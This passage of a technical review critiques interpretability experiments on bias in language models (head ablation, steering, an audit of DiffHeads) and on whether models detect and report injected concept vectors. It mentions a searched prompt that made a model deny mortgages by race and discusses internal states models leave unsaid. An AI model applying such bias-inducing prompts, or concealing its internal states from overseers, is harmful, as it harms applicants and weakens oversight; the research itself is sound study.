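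Many of the other heads reduced the effect. They are natural candidates for the exposing test, but a head can reduce a stereotyped preference without responding to the stereotype, for example by attending to the other person in the sentence. The experiment also changed only where the heads attended, not the strength of their outputs. It shows that some components carry the bias and others counteract it, in a model whose overall bias is already visible.

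### Hiring decisions that the reasoning does not explain

Karvonen and Marks studied language models' decisions about whether to interview job candidates. With simple prompts, the models showed little bias when instructed not to discriminate. Adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men. They persisted when the researchers removed phrases about diversity from the company description.

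Keyword searches and an automated review found no mention of race or gender in the written explanations of three commercial models. Karvonen and Marks also checked Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations for 63 resumes on which its decision changed with the candidate's group, and again found none. The bias was still visible to anyone who compared the decisions.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. At every layer and token position, they moved the race and gender coordinates to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The gaps fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by amounts ranging from 0.1 points for Mistral Small to 3.7 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3. Setting the coordinates to zero had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

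This is good evidence that the open models' decisions depended on group information along these directions. It doesn't show the same for the decisions whose explanations revealed no bias, because those came from commercial models, whose activations Karvonen and Marks did not edit. It also doesn't show that anything suppressed the bias in the simple prompts. Those prompts would be a good setting for the exposing test, because the realistic prompts already show which groups a released bias should favor.

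### When race is missing from the activations

A model can also behave in a biased way because it represents race too weakly. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training meant to make it safe and helpful. On explicit prompts, which asked whether the model agreed with statements linking "black" to bad traits, guilt or weapons, alignment cut biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. On implicit prompts, which asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4% (50% would show no preference).

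Sun and colleagues tested how the smaller 8B models represented "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts by inserting the words' activations into a question about whether a masked word referred to race or colour. Their score was the rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race". It was 0.188 for the aligned model and −0.022 for the base model, so the aligned model leaned towards colour. When the prompts used names associated with a race, the aligned model's score was −0.345, so it could still represent race.

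Replacing the words' activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced biased answers in the aligned 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%. Sun and colleagues suggest that safeguards respond to the race signal, so they stay inactive when the model reads "black" as a colour. In the exposing test's terms, the race information is close to absent, so there is little for any component to suppress, but the bias still appears in the output.

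Their account predicts that removing race information could increase bias. In the 70B model, implicit prompts with racial names produced only 38.5% biased answers. If the race signal activates a safeguard there, removing the signal should keep the safeguard from activating and expose more biased answers, unless the biased association depends on the same signal.

The implicit test may not measure racial bias. When the prompt stated that "black" and "white" were colours, the aligned 70B model gave the same kind of answer 93.6% of the time. The original 91.4% may therefore reflect associations with the colours, in which case the inserted activations changed which meaning of the words the model used.

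### Removing features and subspaces

An ablation can increase measured bias without releasing a hidden bias. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked Gemma-2-9B to match professions with races, genders and levels of education. They then removed features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. In each layer, they selected 100 features by their estimated effect on the answer (attribution) or by their correlation with a demographic label.

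The bias score measured how far the answers departed from an even split between groups or, for education, from US employment statistics. Removing the attribution features for race and names reduced race bias in professions by 34.2% and lowered accuracy at matching names with races by 2.1%. Removing features that both selection methods chose could increase race bias by more than 95%. For education, removing the attribution features increased bias by 75.5%, while removing the correlated features reduced it by about 31%.

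After the ablation, the model answered "Bachelor's degree" far too often, whatever the profession. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse", a return to the most common answer once the model loses the information it used to distinguish professions. The 75.5% rise therefore seems to come from this collapse rather than from the release of a hidden stereotype.

Their measure would not distinguish a released stereotype from a uniform preference for one race. A model that assigned every profession to the same race would get the worst possible score, even though its answers did not depend on the profession. The 95% increase is also hard to interpret without knowing which professions moved towards which race. The exposing test avoids this problem by predicting the sign of the change for each matched pair.

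Jahan removes a four-dimensional gender subspace inside selected heads, which leaves more of the model intact than removing whole heads. Besides GPT-2, Jahan tested DistilGPT-2, a smaller version of it, and BERT and DistilBERT, which fill in missing words. Removing the subspace reduced the average difference in probability between paired pronouns from 46.0 to 19.1 percentage points in BERT, from 10.8 to 2.5 in DistilBERT and from 14.7 to 7.0 in DistilGPT-2. The models' error on ordinary text rose by at most 7.2%, and in BERT it fell slightly.

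The result did not carry over to StereoSet, a separate collection of sentence pairs. GPT-2's score there rose from 60.2% to 61.7%, slightly further from the 50% that means no preference for the stereotyped sentence. Jahan had used the same pronoun sentences to rank the heads, find the subspaces and measure the improvement, so the main result may partly reflect a fit to them. The measure also averages absolute differences, which shrink if both pronouns simply become less likely. Jahan presents the method as a way to locate and repair biased outputs and makes no claim about their cause.

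The results of ranking and zeroing whole attention heads are even harder to interpret, partly because text damaged by the ablation can get better fairness scores, as *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) reports.

### The closest experiment

Tripathy and Buckmann studied a bias that the output did not show, so their work is closer to the exposing test than any of these ablations is. Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of the mortgage applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in 22 of the 1,500 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 the Black name. The difference between the approval and denial logits did not depend significantly on race either, so there was no sign of a bias that other factors outweighed.

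The average difference in activations between the groups grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applications with White names and added multiples of it to the residual stream, shifting the activations towards the average for Black names. Adding 40 times the difference in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all the approvals into denials, but doing the same in late layers had little effect. When they added the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, ten times was enough to reverse all 32 decisions.

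Pushing denied applications with Black names towards the White average reversed far fewer decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this asymmetry as a sign of directional bias. But Gemma-3 denied almost three quarters of all applications, so any strong push might produce denials more easily than approvals, regardless of what the push represented. Qwen2.5-14B showed the opposite asymmetry, and steering was most effective on applications with Black names. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering did not reliably reverse decisions.

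The placebo vectors, built from names within one group, reversed far fewer approvals. But they were also shorter, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push. The vectors from different layers also differed in length, with the one from layer 46 much longer than the one from layer 24. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would make both comparisons fairer.

Adding a direction shows that a model can respond to it but doesn't show that the model was suppressing it. The average difference between the groups was about 1% of the size of the activations, and the interventions multiplied this difference many times. At its natural size, it may have been too weak to affect the output. An artificially strong signal can also cause effects of its own. In *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024), adding a bias vector made the model refuse to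 answer rather than give more biased answers.

Tripathy and Buckmann give a further reason to suspect suppression. The length of the group difference dropped from about 1,200 to about 8 in the last layer, and they interpret this drop as a final safeguard. It might also come from the rescaling before the unembedding. Cosine similarity, which ignores length, helps to distinguish these explanations. The cosine similarity between paired activations should have risen if the last layer had erased the group difference, but it fell slightly.

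They also showed that the right instructions can produce a bias. A second model searched for prompts that would lower approvals for Black names only. The most effective prompt told the model to treat names and regional markers as signs of "social credibility", and on new applications it led to approval rates of 37.6% for White names and 10.0% for Black names. The model could evidently use the names when told to, but this doesn't show that it had been suppressing a bias under the ordinary prompt.

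Refusals can hide a bias in a different way. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) found unfair preferences in ten models after reducing refusals. Their checks suggested that the intervention had not created these preferences.

The mortgage applications would suit the missing experiment. A researcher could use half the names to find components after layer 24 that reduce the group difference in the decision logits, then dampen those components on applications with the other names. Based on the steering results, approvals in Gemma-3 should become less likely for Black names than for White ones, while the credit score keeps its influence. If approvals still did not differ by group, even though the model's internal representations of the groups became more distinct, the group information would more likely be unused than suppressed.

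## What do "bias heads" measure, and what does ablating them do?

Most studies that ablate attention heads to investigate bias look for heads that produce it, not heads that suppress it, as the exposing test does. Researchers give every head a bias score, zero or scale down the highest-scoring heads, and check whether a measure of unfairness falls. If it does, they usually conclude that those heads produced the bias. But things other than bias can affect both the score and the measure, such as how often the model declines to answer.

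### Scores from gradients

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias A-head?*, scored heads in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 by their effect on a standard measure of stereotyping. This measure, the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), compares the vectors that the model's last layer produces for different words. For a word $w$ such as "emotional", let

$$s(w) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,b)$$

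where $A$ is a list of female words and $B$ a list of male ones. If $X$ contains words that stereotypes link with women and $Y$ words that they link with men, then

$$\text{SEAT} = \frac{\big|\text{mean}_{X}\, s - \text{mean}_{Y}\, s\big|}{\text{std}_{X \cup Y}\, s}, \qquad b_h = \frac{\partial\, \text{SEAT}}{\partial m_h}$$

Here $m_h$ is a number, normally 1, that multiplies the output of head $h$. A positive score $b_h$ means weakening the head slightly would lower SEAT, and a negative score means it would raise SEAT. Since the score is the slope at $m_h = 1$, it only approximates the effect of removing the head, which sets $m_h$ to 0.

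In BERT, 45 of the 144 heads had positive scores for gender. Yang and colleagues removed several sets of heads and also measured pseudo-perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Heads removed from BERT | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| Three highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| Three lowest scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| Three at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
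| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

The heads with the lowest scores are the most relevant to suppression, because removing them increased the measured bias. But the increase is small, and without a range for random sets of heads, it is hard to tell 1.39 from 1.36. GPT-2 might be a better model to examine because it had more heads with strongly negative scores than BERT and a much lower SEAT score (0.351), as one would expect if some heads offset a stereotype that others produce. However, the table includes ablations only for BERT.

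Choosing heads by their effect on SEAT and then evaluating them with SEAT is circular, so Yang and colleagues repeated the test with a measure based on the probabilities BERT gives to "she" and "he". Removing the 15 highest-scoring heads lowered the bias linking men with maths and women with the arts from 1.23 to 0.71. The bias linking men with careers and women with family fell only from 1.39 to 1.28, and removing all 45 heads raised it to 1.57. A head's effect on word vectors therefore does not reliably predict its effect on the output.

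### Scaling heads down and fine-tuning

Hossain, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inclusive Language Models*, weakened heads instead of removing them. They worked with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. In one example, the speaker is frustrated with both a grandfather and a daughter, and the question asks who probably has an okay memory. The right answer is "Unknown". For each question $q$ with context $c$, they measured how much the context changes the probabilities of the answers $o$:

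$$\text{CI} = \sum_o P(o \mid c,q)\,\log\frac{P(o \mid c,q)}{P(o \mid q)}$$

They correlated each head's strongest attention weight with this context influence score. They then scaled down the query, key and value weights of the most strongly correlated heads and fine-tuned the model on 1,000 unbiased examples.

If the probabilities of the three options add up to 1, the score is the KL divergence between the answer distributions with and without context. It is high whenever the context changes the answer, even if the context contains good evidence for the new answer. The score therefore picks out heads that matter for using context, which may have nothing to do with stereotypes.

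For Llama 3.2-3B, the BBQ bias score fell from 0.68 to 0.54 with fine-tuning alone, to 0.48 with scaling alone and to 0.40 with both. But this score is an error rate, calculated as one minus the share of correct answers. A model that guessed among three options would score 0.67, almost the same as the unmodified model. Much of the improvement could come from answering questions better in general. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also rose from 0.51 to 0.61.

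The results for individual heads are less reliable. Their baseline BBQ scores range from 0.67 to 0.74, although they all come from the same unmodified Llama model and should be identical. Hossain and colleagues used head 14 as a control because it had little connection with bias, but the heaviest scaling of that head lowered the BBQ score from 0.72 to 0.66. It also lowered the MMLU score from 0.51 to 0.22, which is worse than guessing among four options, so a damaged model can look less biased.

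### Comparing direct and step-by-step answers

Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, scored heads on answers the model wrote itself. They asked questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and told the model either to answer directly or to think step by step. Across eight models, thinking step by step reduced unfair answers by 44% to 97%. Their method, DiffHeads, is meant to find the heads that cause this difference.

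A second language model labels each answer. An answer is unfair if it chooses either group and fair if it declines to choose. DiffHeads then has three steps:

1. For the fair and the unfair answers separately, measure how strongly each head's output points towards a reference direction $\bar v$ taken from the first few tokens of the answer: $$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big[\big(W_O^h z_{h,r}\big)\cdot \bar v\Big]_+^2$$ Here $R$ is the set of token positions in the answer, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero.
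2. Subtract the average score in each layer and divide by the standard deviation, so that layers with large outputs do not dominate the ranking.
3. Zero the heads that rank among the top $k$ for unfair answers but not for fair ones.

The table gives the percentage of unfair answers. In the two-turn version, the model receives the question first and the two groups in a second message.

| Model and turns | Direct: original | Direct: random heads zeroed | Direct: chosen heads zeroed | Step by step: original | Step by step: random heads zeroed | Step by step: chosen heads zeroed |
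|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 | 22.1 | 21.6 | 14.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, one | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 | 26.5 | 31.8 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, two | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 2.2 |

Summed over the four rows, unfairness falls by 49.4% for direct answers and 40.3% for step-by-step answers, which are the figures Han and colleagues report. They also checked the judge model's labels against the majority vote of five human annotators on 200 answers. The two agreed 97% of the time for direct answers and 91% for step-by-step answers.

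Unfairness could fall because the model declines to answer more often. To address this, Han and colleagues tested DiffHeads on BBQ, where they argued that declining does not help, and unfairness fell from 13.56 to 5.45. But "Unknown" is the right answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions, so a model that had become more reluctant to choose could still improve. Separate results for ambiguous and unambiguous questions would show whether this happened.

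An early experiment on Qwen also fits poorly with the idea that the chosen heads produce bias. Zeroing these "unfair" heads changed unfairness by up to 17 points for direct answers and 60 for step-by-step answers, while zeroing the same number of "fair" heads changed it by at most 2 and 7. The plots show only the size of each change, not its direction, but Han and colleagues describe the changes from the "unfair" heads as increases. If so, these heads were suppressing unfair answers in that experiment.

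### What the score tracks

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, an audit of this method, repeated it on the same two models. The audit posed 60 questions in both styles and gave the model a persona, because without one Qwen produced only five unfair answers, too few to score heads with. The difference between the two styles reappeared. Among answers that could count as fair or unfair, 80.0% of Qwen's direct answers and 22.5% of its step-by-step answers were unfair. For Llama, the figures were 77.8% and 16.7%.

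The audit then ranked the heads again on the same data, this time ignoring the fairness labels and comparing long answers with short ones. The two rankings correlated at −0.950 on Qwen and −0.768 on Llama, although they should have had little in common if the original score measured bias. Nine of Qwen's ten highest-scoring "bias heads" were among the ten heads most strongly tied to short answers. A simple explanation is that naming a group takes fewer words than declining to name one. On Qwen, unfair answers averaged 35 tokens and fair ones 105. Four further checks also pointed to length, including one that scored only the first 12 tokens of each answer.

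All of this evidence came from data in which short answers were usually unfair. To separate answer length from the unfair label, the audit added two prompts, one asking for a choice with a detailed explanation and the other for a single short sentence, which produced long unfair answers and short fair ones. The score from the same ten heads still correlated with length at −0.758 when all four prompts were pooled. Within each prompt, the correlation was −0.679 for direct answers, −0.277 for detailed ones, −0.025 for short ones and +0.224 for step-by-step ones. Among the short answers, length explained 1% of the variance in the score, while the unfair label correlated with the score at 0.690.

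The short answers were similar in length, so length could explain little of the variation among them, although the audit treats them as decisive. The comparison between prompts is stronger evidence. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variance in the score, more than length (43%) or the label (27%). The short-answer and step-by-step prompts raised the score, while the detailed prompt, which produced answers of intermediate length, lowered it. A score that simply rose or fell with length could not produce that order. The prompts differed in wording, format and the position of the instruction, so the experiment does not show which of these mattered.

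It is also unclear whether the score has anything to do with unfairness. In 59 of the 60 short answers, the label matched whether the answer named a group. This is partly by definition, because an answer counts as unfair only if it names a group. The formula makes the problem worse because it takes its reference direction from the answer itself. If the answer is "Men are more trustworthy", a head that copies "men" from the question would score highly, but a model needs such a head to answer any either-or question. Computing the same scores for a choice between tea and coffee would help distinguish heads that favour a group from heads that name an option.

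Han and colleagues expected the bias heads to be in the last attention layer. The audit did not find them concentrated in late layers for any of eight combinations of model, scoring variant and labelling rule.

### Ablating the chosen heads and their opposites

Han and colleagues do not specify $k$ or the exact reference direction. The audit took the top 20 heads and removed those that also ranked highly for fair answers, which left ten. It tried two reference directions, one from the model's final layer and one from the same layer as the head. It also selected heads that ranked highly for fair answers but not for unfair ones. It then zeroed each set and tested the models on 80 new questions. Before ablation, the unfair share was 76.2% on Qwen and 70.8% on Llama. The table shows how many answers changed.

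| Model | Reference direction | "Unfair" heads zeroed: to fair / to unfair | "Fair" heads zeroed: to fair / to unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final layer | 1 / 2 | 0 / 8 |
| Qwen | Same layer | 0 / 8 | 1 / 8 |
| Llama | Same layer | 3 / 11 | 0 / 13 |
| Llama | Final layer | Excluded (damaged text) | 0 / 16 |

Ablation did not reduce unfairness in any of the usable results. Zeroing the supposed bias heads increased the number of unfair answers, slightly in some cases and clearly in others. Across the four tests, zeroing the "fair" heads turned 45 fair answers unfair and only one unfair answer fair. The audit uses this result as a positive control because it shows the experiment could detect an effect of ablation.

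Ablating ten sets of random heads from the same layers as the chosen heads gave widely varying results. On Qwen, one set damaged the text too badly to use, and the other nine gave unfair shares from 64.1% to 100%. On Llama, the eight usable sets gave shares from 60.3% to 88.6%. With only one random set, the usual control in this research, ablation could therefore have appeared to make a model much fairer, much less fair or neither.

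The random sets also weaken the claim that the "fair" heads are special. The changes on Qwen were almost all in one direction, but in five of the nine usable random draws, every changed answer moved the same way. One random set eliminated all 19 of Qwen's refusals, while the "fair" heads eliminated eight. The evidence is stronger on Llama, where zeroing the "fair" heads chosen with the same-layer direction raised the unfair share above the range produced by the random sets.

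However, two random sets of heads in Qwen increased refusals from 19 to 27 when ablated. The experiment could therefore detect changes both towards and away from fairness, so the failure of the "unfair" heads is more convincing than it would be with the positive control alone.

The audit differs from the original experiment in several ways. It used 60 questions to identify heads, while Han and colleagues used sets of 100 answers. The audit describes its 60 questions as a reduction from 2,516, but Han and colleagues used that larger number for evaluation. The personas may matter more than this difference in scale. Qwen gave unfair direct answers 80.0% of the time in the audit and 31.7% in the original one-turn test. The audit also compressed the models' weights to 4 bits, scored only the first 64 tokens of each answer and did not check its scoring against the original code.

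A rule based on the first 250 characters of each answer replaced the judge model. The rule agreed with a human on 86.7% of 120 answers, but the audit's author was the only annotator. Ablating the "unfair" heads more than doubled the length of the answers, and the rule was less accurate on answers longer than 250 characters.

Random variation does not easily explain the original result. DiffHeads lowered Llama's unfairness by 29 points in the one-turn test, while no usable random set of heads in the audit lowered it by more than about 12. The audit shows that the effect does not carry over to a similar setting. Repeating the experiment with the original code and prompts would show whether the effect holds in the original setting.

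### Broken text that counts as fair

In the test that the audit excluded, zeroing Llama's "unfair" heads, chosen with the final-layer direction, lowered the share of unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points, to 58.2%. The audit calculated this share without 25 of the 80 answers, which were too damaged or unclear to classify. Counting them as "not unfair" would have lowered the share to 40% and made the damage look like an even larger improvement.

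Leaving out the unclassifiable answers does not fully solve the problem, because damaged text can also be mistaken for a refusal. On an earlier set of 100 questions, Qwen had chosen a group 98 times. Zeroing one random set of heads appeared to make 19 of these answers fair. Fourteen of the 19 contained obvious faults, such as the doubled word in "People from the the north", compared with 20 of the other 81 answers. The effect disappeared when the audit dropped all the faulty answers.

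Han and colleagues gave their judge only two labels, fair and unfair, so it had to assign one of them even to an incoherent answer. They also tested whether ablation harmed the models' other abilities. Llama's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.1% in mathematics and from 58.8% to 52.1% on general knowledge, and Qwen's fell less. Those tests do not show whether the answers to the fairness questions were still coherent.

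### Hidden preferences or lost refusals

Zeroing ten "fair" heads makes the model choose between two groups when it had previously declined to. This need not reveal a suppressed bias, because a model that stops declining has little else to say when the question offers two groups. The audit counts either choice as unfair and does not report which group the model chose.

Suppose the model is about to answer whether men or women are more trustworthy, and it can open its answer in three ways. Each percentage is one opening's share of the three openings' combined probability.

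| | Refusal | "Men" | "Women" | "Men" minus "Women" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 5.0 (77%) | 3.2 (13%) | 3.0 (10%) | 0.2 |
| Only the refusal is lost | 1.0 (6%) | 3.2 (52%) | 3.0 (42%) | 0.2 |
| A preference is released | 1.0 (2%) | 5.0 (87%) | 3.0 (12%) | 2.0 |

The model writes "Men" after either ablation because the audit always took the most likely token, so even a trivial preference of 0.2, perhaps due to "men" coming first in the question, decides every answer. If the model strongly favoured men before the ablation but favoured refusing even more, the preference would have been outweighed rather than suppressed.

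The existing evidence better fits the explanation that ablation removed refusals. The audit cites earlier research that traced refusals to a single direction and to small sets of heads. Refusals in this experiment also depended heavily on the prompt. Without ablation, Qwen gave unfair answers to 96.7% of 61 questions with the full persona and 18.0% without it. The ablation may have made the model follow its persona more closely, which would produce the same counts even if the model had no stable view of either group.

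A test for a hidden preference would need to record which group the model names, then ask each question again with the groups in reverse order. A model relying on a stereotype should name the same group in both orders, while one that habitually picks the first option would name a different group each time. When the audit removed the heads chosen with the final-layer direction, eight of Qwen's answers changed. If the model were equally likely to name either group, at least seven of those eight answers would have to match the stereotype for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

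## Does ablation uncover states that a model denies or leaves unsaid?

A model's activations can also carry information about the model itself or its situation, such as whether someone has altered its activations or whether the text it is reading is a test. Alterations are convenient to study because the researcher makes them and so knows whether the model's answer is correct. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and almost never reported one when there was none.

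### A "yes" that fades before the output

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran a stricter version of the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. They used vectors for nine concepts, including cats, death and programming, and followed three steps:

1. They added a concept vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a fixed first exchange, and stored the keys and values that its attention heads computed there.
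2. They removed the vector and added a second message asking the model about an injected concept.
3. They gave the model the opening "The answer is" and measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

The visible text was the same with and without an injection, so the model could not infer the injection from strange wording. Any difference in its answer had to come through the stored keys and values.

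When the prompt gave no background information, the model answered "no". The final probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Under the logit lens, however, injected and ordinary runs began to differ at about layer 48. The gap peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" under injection came close to 100% in the best conditions. That probability then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues next added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The final probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

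The lens shows where the "yes" signal rises and then fades just before the output. This pattern looks like suppression, but the lens doesn't show what removes the signal. In a blog post on an earlier version of the study, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues suggest several causes without settling on one. Training may have taught the model to deny introspection, the model may have learned from ordinary text that AI assistants cannot introspect, or its late layers may default to cautious answers on unfamiliar questions.

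A second measurement suggests that a tendency to deny isn't the whole explanation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts plus a "no injection" option, and used the logit lens to read which number it favoured. The match between the injected and chosen concepts also weakened in the last layers, even though the calculation left out the "no injection" option. A component that only promoted denial should not make the nine concepts harder to tell apart. A direct test would be to ablate late components in both injected and ordinary runs. If those components suppress a true "yes", ablating them should restore it mainly in the injected runs.

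The document's effect is also hard to interpret. A prompt that wrongly described the injection as a change to the model's weights worked about as well as the correct description. A vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient worked best when accompanied by meaningless filler text, with an accuracy of 84% averaged over injected and ordinary runs. In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so it can't simply be removing an obstacle that all these models share.

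### Does an injection push the model towards "yes" on any question?

Macar and colleagues describe an objection from the researcher Victor Godet, who found that steering Mistral-22B made "yes" more likely by a similar amount on the question about injected thoughts and on unrelated questions, such as whether the model believed that 1 + 1 = 3. If an injection makes "yes" more likely whenever the usual answer is "no", a "yes" to the question about injected thoughts isn't evidence that the model noticed the injection.

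Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested for this with control questions. The table gives the largest change in the probability of "yes" that an injection caused across the background documents.

| Type of question | Example | Largest change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| About the injection | Whether a concept was injected | 39.1 |
| Clear factual answer | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | Under 0.2 |
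| No agreed answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 |
| Easily mistaken | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 |

The factual questions are a weaker control than the questions with no agreed answer. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% corresponds to an increase of about 4.4 in the logit difference between "yes" and "no". If the probability of "yes" on a factual question started at 0.001%, the same increase would raise it only to 0.08%, which is within the limit in the table. On the questions with no agreed answer, the probability starts near 50%, so the same increase would raise it to about 99%. It actually changed by at most 8 percentage points, so a uniform push towards "yes" cannot explain the result.

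The results for the easily mistaken questions are less conclusive. With some prompts, the answers to these questions shifted more than the answer to the question about the injection, so an injection may have a larger effect wherever the model is unsure. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect on the answer about the injection, so the model was not responding to just any disturbance.

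Another objection is that a model may say it noticed something and then guess the concept, in which case its report may not reflect the injection at all. According to vgel and colleagues, Qwen could not name the injected concept without help, and open models tend to give generic answers such as "apple". Claude Sonnet 4.5 also has a default answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues made it begin its answer by claiming to have detected a thought, and its most likely guess without any injection was "elephant".

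The list of nine concepts gave better results. Under the best prompt, the model's choice carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. The earlier version of the study, which tested fewer prompts, reported 1.36 bits. The model picked "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never picked "cats" or "bread" when those were the right answers.

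Generic noise would not produce this pattern, but priming could. A vector that promotes the idea of death may make "death" stand out in a list whether or not the model detects the injection. In Qwen 32B, the prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (r = 0.68), which is consistent with both depending on the same ability. The correlation was not significant in either of the two larger models.

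*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no sign in the answers of eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, that they detected changes to their own activations, attention heads or learned features. The study asked the models whether anything had changed, both after real changes and in sham runs where nothing had. Pooled over 11,216 pairs of runs, the answers separated real changes from shams with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that Ferrara had fine-tuned for the task got all 200 of its test runs right, so the method could have detected the ability if the eight models had it.

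Linear probes could nevertheless detect the changes from the activations, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0% in the two models that Ferrara examined most closely. This is a fairly easy test, because Ferrara had put the changes into those activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the yes-or-no answer never varied, but the model's stated confidence in it separated real changes from sham ones with a score of 0.647.

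Ferrara's result limits what one can conclude from a model's own statements, but it doesn't contradict the Qwen 32B result. That model would also have seemed unable to detect injections if Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had given it only the plain prompt and sampled its answers. Neither study ablated anything to find out why the answer stays the same.

### Features that promote "No"

Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, to find how it detects them. They first replaced the output of one later layer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the MLP output at layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Ablating whole layers of attention heads made little difference.

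They then split the MLP outputs into features with transcoders, networks that approximate an MLP layer's output as a sum of a few learned directions. They calculated each feature's direct contribution to the logit difference between "Yes" and "No", and took the 200 with the most negative contributions as candidate "gates". These features are often most active when there is no injection and become less active as its strength increases, whether the researcher adds or subtracts the concept vector. Earlier features, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Each responds to certain concepts, and their outputs reduce the activation of the gates, which weakens support for the default "No".

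Macar and colleagues use "ablation" in an unusual sense here, to mean setting a gate to the value it has without an injection, which switches it back on. Doing this to the top gates during injected runs lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead gave the gates in ordinary runs the values they have during an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

They also tested the link between the two groups of features by ablating all the evidence carriers they had identified for the strongest gate. This roughly doubled the gate's activation for six example concepts, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Ablating only the highest-ranked carriers had little effect on the model's answers, probably because hundreds of thousands of such features each contribute a small amount.

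The gates suppress the answer "Yes", but a "Yes" that appears when they are off does not necessarily reflect suppressed knowledge. In the reverse experiment, there was no injection to detect, so every claim to have detected one was false. Switching off the gates removes a default answer, much as ablating some heads in the fairness experiments removed refusals. The information about the injection is in whatever switches the gates off.

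To look for suppressed information, a researcher could switch off the gates in injected runs where the model had answered "No", do the same in ordinary runs, and compare how high the preference for "Yes" rises. If evidence of the injection reaches the answer only through the gates, fixing them at the same value should make the two kinds of run look alike. A higher final preference for "Yes" in the injected runs would mean that the evidence also reaches the answer by another route.

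Macar and colleagues also tested whether the easily detected concepts simply point along a single "yes" direction. They found the direction that best separated the average of these concepts from the average of the others, and swapped only that part of the vectors between the groups. Detection of the easily detected concepts fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping everything except that part also lowered it, to 44.4%, so both parts of the vector matter.

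In another test, the model detected both the difference between two concept vectors and its exact opposite for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts. This couldn't happen if detection required a high coordinate along one direction, because reversing a vector reverses the sign of its coordinate, so at most one of the two opposites could be detected. Ablating the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" also had no meaningful effect. A general push towards "yes" may still help the model detect some concepts, but it can't explain these results on its own.

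The evidence suggests that post-training developed the model's ability to detect injected thoughts rather than burying it. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of runs without an injection and at about the same rate with one. Its strongest gate also responded much less to injections than it did after post-training. In OLMo, a model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, false claims fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A "Yes" therefore seems to be informative partly because the model answers "No" by default.

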